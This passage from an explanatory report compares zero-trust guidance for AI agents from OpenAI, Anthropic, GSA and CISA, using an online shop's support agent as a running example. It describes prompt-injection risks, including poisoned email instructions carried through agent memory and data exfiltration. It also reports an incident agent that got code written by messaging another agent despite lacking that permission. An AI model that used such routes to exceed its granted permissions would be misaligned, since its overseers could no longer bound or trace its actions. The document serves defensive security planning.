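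To set permissions, the shop can start with what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must decide independently. The shop might let the agent refund up to €50 on the order in the open case and send larger refunds to an employee. Without a daily limit, the agent could still issue a thousand refunds of €49. The sub-agent that reads the courier's website should have no access to refunds or customers' records. It should return its answer in fixed fields, such as a delivery date, as the invoice details were in Alhindi's accounting test.

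Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions from an agent's list of tools, so the support agent shouldn't be able to delete orders at all. The shop should also limit the internet addresses the agent can contact, so that an attacker who manipulates it has fewer ways to send stolen data out. But the agent also writes to customers, so the shop should allow it to reply only to the address on the order.

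OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the work, the agent and task, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. The shop should add the case number to every entry, including those for sub-agents, so that an investigator can trace a refund to the email that prompted it. Customers' emails may contain private details, and OpenAI advises keeping references and records of decisions instead of collecting all the content.

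The shop needs to be able to halt the agent's work on one case, disable refunds while the agent keeps answering questions, or shut the agent down completely. DataRobot says that revoking an agent's access shouldn't affect anyone else's credentials, so the agent can't stay on the shared account where the team found it. OpenAI recommends practising these responses before giving an agent broad autonomy. During the exercise, employees should answer the emails themselves to make sure they still can.

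When the shop replaces the agent, GSA's procedure is to save the agent's logs, settings and access records, remove its access everywhere, disable its accounts, update the directory and tell everyone affected. The shop should also cancel the courier's key and keep the old identifier on file, because a customer may dispute a refund long after the agent is gone.

### Anthropic's tiers and phases

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announces a longer guide that sorts security measures into three tiers. The announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but the guide, as quoted in Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. "Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement and the top tier in the guide. It is also the third of CISA's four stages. A supplier that describes its product as "Advanced"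 should say which scale it means.

Foundation is the minimum tier and is enough on its own only for small teams. Most organisations should aim for Enterprise, while Advanced suits regulated industries and national security. Even Foundation requires each agent to have a unique cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens. Enterprise adds certificates and mutual TLS, and Advanced adds keys held in hardware. Static keys don't qualify for any tier, which means many companies in recent surveys would fall short of Foundation. Pomerium sells access software, so it has an interest in a demanding minimum.

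SuanNi, in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, lists the guide's eight phases:

1. Agree on security, compliance and business requirements.
2. Check the origin of models and software components.
3. Define the agent's limits and give it an identity.
4. Defend against prompt injection.
5. Restrict its tools.
6. Secure its credentials.
7. Protect its memory.
8. Measure how well the controls work.

This order suits a team building a new agent, but in SuanNi's summary, no phase covers finding agents already in use or retiring old ones. The phase on memory does fill a gap in GSA's playbook. If the support agent keeps notes between cases, an instruction in one customer's email could affect how it treats the next customer. The guide recommends keeping memory separate for each session or user and letting it expire.

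The guide also promotes "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent may decide as well as what it may reach. For example, the newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests that when an agent needs information from a database, developers can give it a fixed query with a few values to fill in, rather than letting it write its own. This restricts the agent's tools and works with any identity type.

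Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticises the guide for having no named authors or sources and for getting the history of zero trust wrong, but calls its security advice competent. It also reports that Sean Connelly, who co-wrote NIST's zero-trust architecture and CISA's model, thinks the basic tactics still apply to agents. Connelly particularly likes the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Diffuser is less sure that making an attack tedious is useless, since attackers also have to pay for the AI they use.

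### How Anthropic adopted its own agents

Clinton's article describes what a security team did in practice. The team asks four questions about each proposed agent:

- What untrusted content does it read?
- What can it do, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it cause?
- Can the team see what it does and distinguish its actions from a user's?

The first question covers the risk missing from GSA's scoring.

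According to Clinton, Anthropic's agents use one of two ordinary kinds of identity. An agent with one job, such as sorting support tickets, has its own service account. An agent that an employee uses at a keyboard works under that employee's credentials, and the employee is accountable for the result. Clinton warns about the cases in between, where an agent uses someone's delegated authority in systems that the person isn't watching.

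This is strong support for treating agents as ordinary identities, because it comes from a company that builds agents and uses them heavily. But it does not fit well with Anthropic's own guide, which recommends a distinct identity for every agent. Clinton partly resolves this by requiring logs that separate an agent's actions from its user's. As of July 2026, though, Cowork's activity appeared in a separate monitoring stream and not in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

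One of Clinton's examples is an agent that helps with security incidents. It could read production logs, post on Slack and draft a report, but it couldn't edit or delete anything. Clinton says it read no untrusted content, because its input came from internal systems. That may be optimistic, since production logs often record text from outsiders, such as the web addresses they request.

In November 2025 Anthropic switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person had joined. It then asked another agent on Slack, which could write code, to fix the problem, and a person reviewed the fix before it went live. Anthropic liked the result and made this kind of cooperation a regular part of its process.

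The incident agent had no permission to write code, but its permission to post on Slack was enough to get code written. A list of an agent's permissions can understate what it can do if other agents act on its messages. A new identity type would not have changed this unless the coding agent had rules about which agents could give it work. The incident also shows that a model upgrade should trigger a new review. OpenAI's checklist calls for one when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run, but doesn't explicitly mention a new model.

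### Where the labs' advice differs

| | Anthropic's guide | Clinton | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Agree on requirements | Assess the use case under most internal pressure | List existing agents and their owners |
| Identity | Unique and cryptographic for every agent | Service account, or the employee's credentials | Distinct from staff identities |
| Main limits | Least agency, stricter at each tier | Permitted tools, actions and destinations | Access for one task; separate checks before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers |
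| Preparing for change | Expect today's higher tiers to become the norm | Plan for the models of six months' time | Review the agent when its reach or autonomy changes |
| In an incident | Automate the record-keeping; people decide on containment | Disable one action, one group's access or all connectors | Stop the work and revoke access |

OpenAI's starting point is the most useful for a company that already has unknown agents. Clinton's suits a security team under pressure to approve something, because its four questions identify the conditions for approval. They disagree mainly over employees' assistants. OpenAI says an agent must not be treated as a staff identity, while Clinton lets an assistant use the employee's credentials if the employee is present and accountable. Clinton's arrangement is simpler, but it relies on someone watching the assistant.

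Both companies sell agents, and neither has published a comparison of incidents before and after adopting these controls. Anthropic can also change its own models and tools when something goes wrong, whereas a bank or hospital would have to ask a supplier. A bank's account of the same process would be better evidence of what an ordinary buyer can manage.

### Starting before zero trust is finished

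Much of this advice assumes a security programme that many organisations don't have. Resilient Cyber argues that most are still between CISA's Traditional and Initial stages, even for human users. This estimate is a judgement based on years of work in the military and federal agencies. Resilient Cyber compares adding controls for agents to "building the third floor while the foundation is still setting". Its reasons for the slow progress include old systems, internal politics and mergers that left companies with several identity providers.

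Organisations can't realistically wait until zero trust is complete, however. CISA says the process "may take years". In its response to public comments, CISA (2023) explains that it added the Initial stage because people had asked for more guidance and more room to progress. According to Diffuser, OMB considered civilian agencies' 2024 targets only a starting point. The US military has to complete 91 activities by 2027 and meet further objectives by 2032. Employees will not wait that long to use agents, and Clinton warns that refusing to allow agents only leads employees to hide their use.

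A company can also make progress on agents before finishing everything else, because CISA allows each pillar to advance at its own pace until the pillars have to work together. New agents are in some ways easier to manage than old software, because a company can require an owner and a short-lived credential for each one from the first day, while replacing an old program's password may mean rewriting the program.

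The first steps need little new technology. A company can list its agents, name their owners, move them off shared accounts and make sure someone knows how to turn them off. Next, it can replace fixed keys, starting with those used by the agents that could do the most damage. The first agents it approves should read only trusted content or be unable to change anything important. It can leave hardware-held keys and a custom identity type until later.

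The main obstacle is old systems that trust every request from inside the network. These systems never check an agent's identity, so even a well-identified agent could do almost anything in them. Until the company can put a gateway in front of such a system to check each request, it should not let agents that read text from outsiders access that system.
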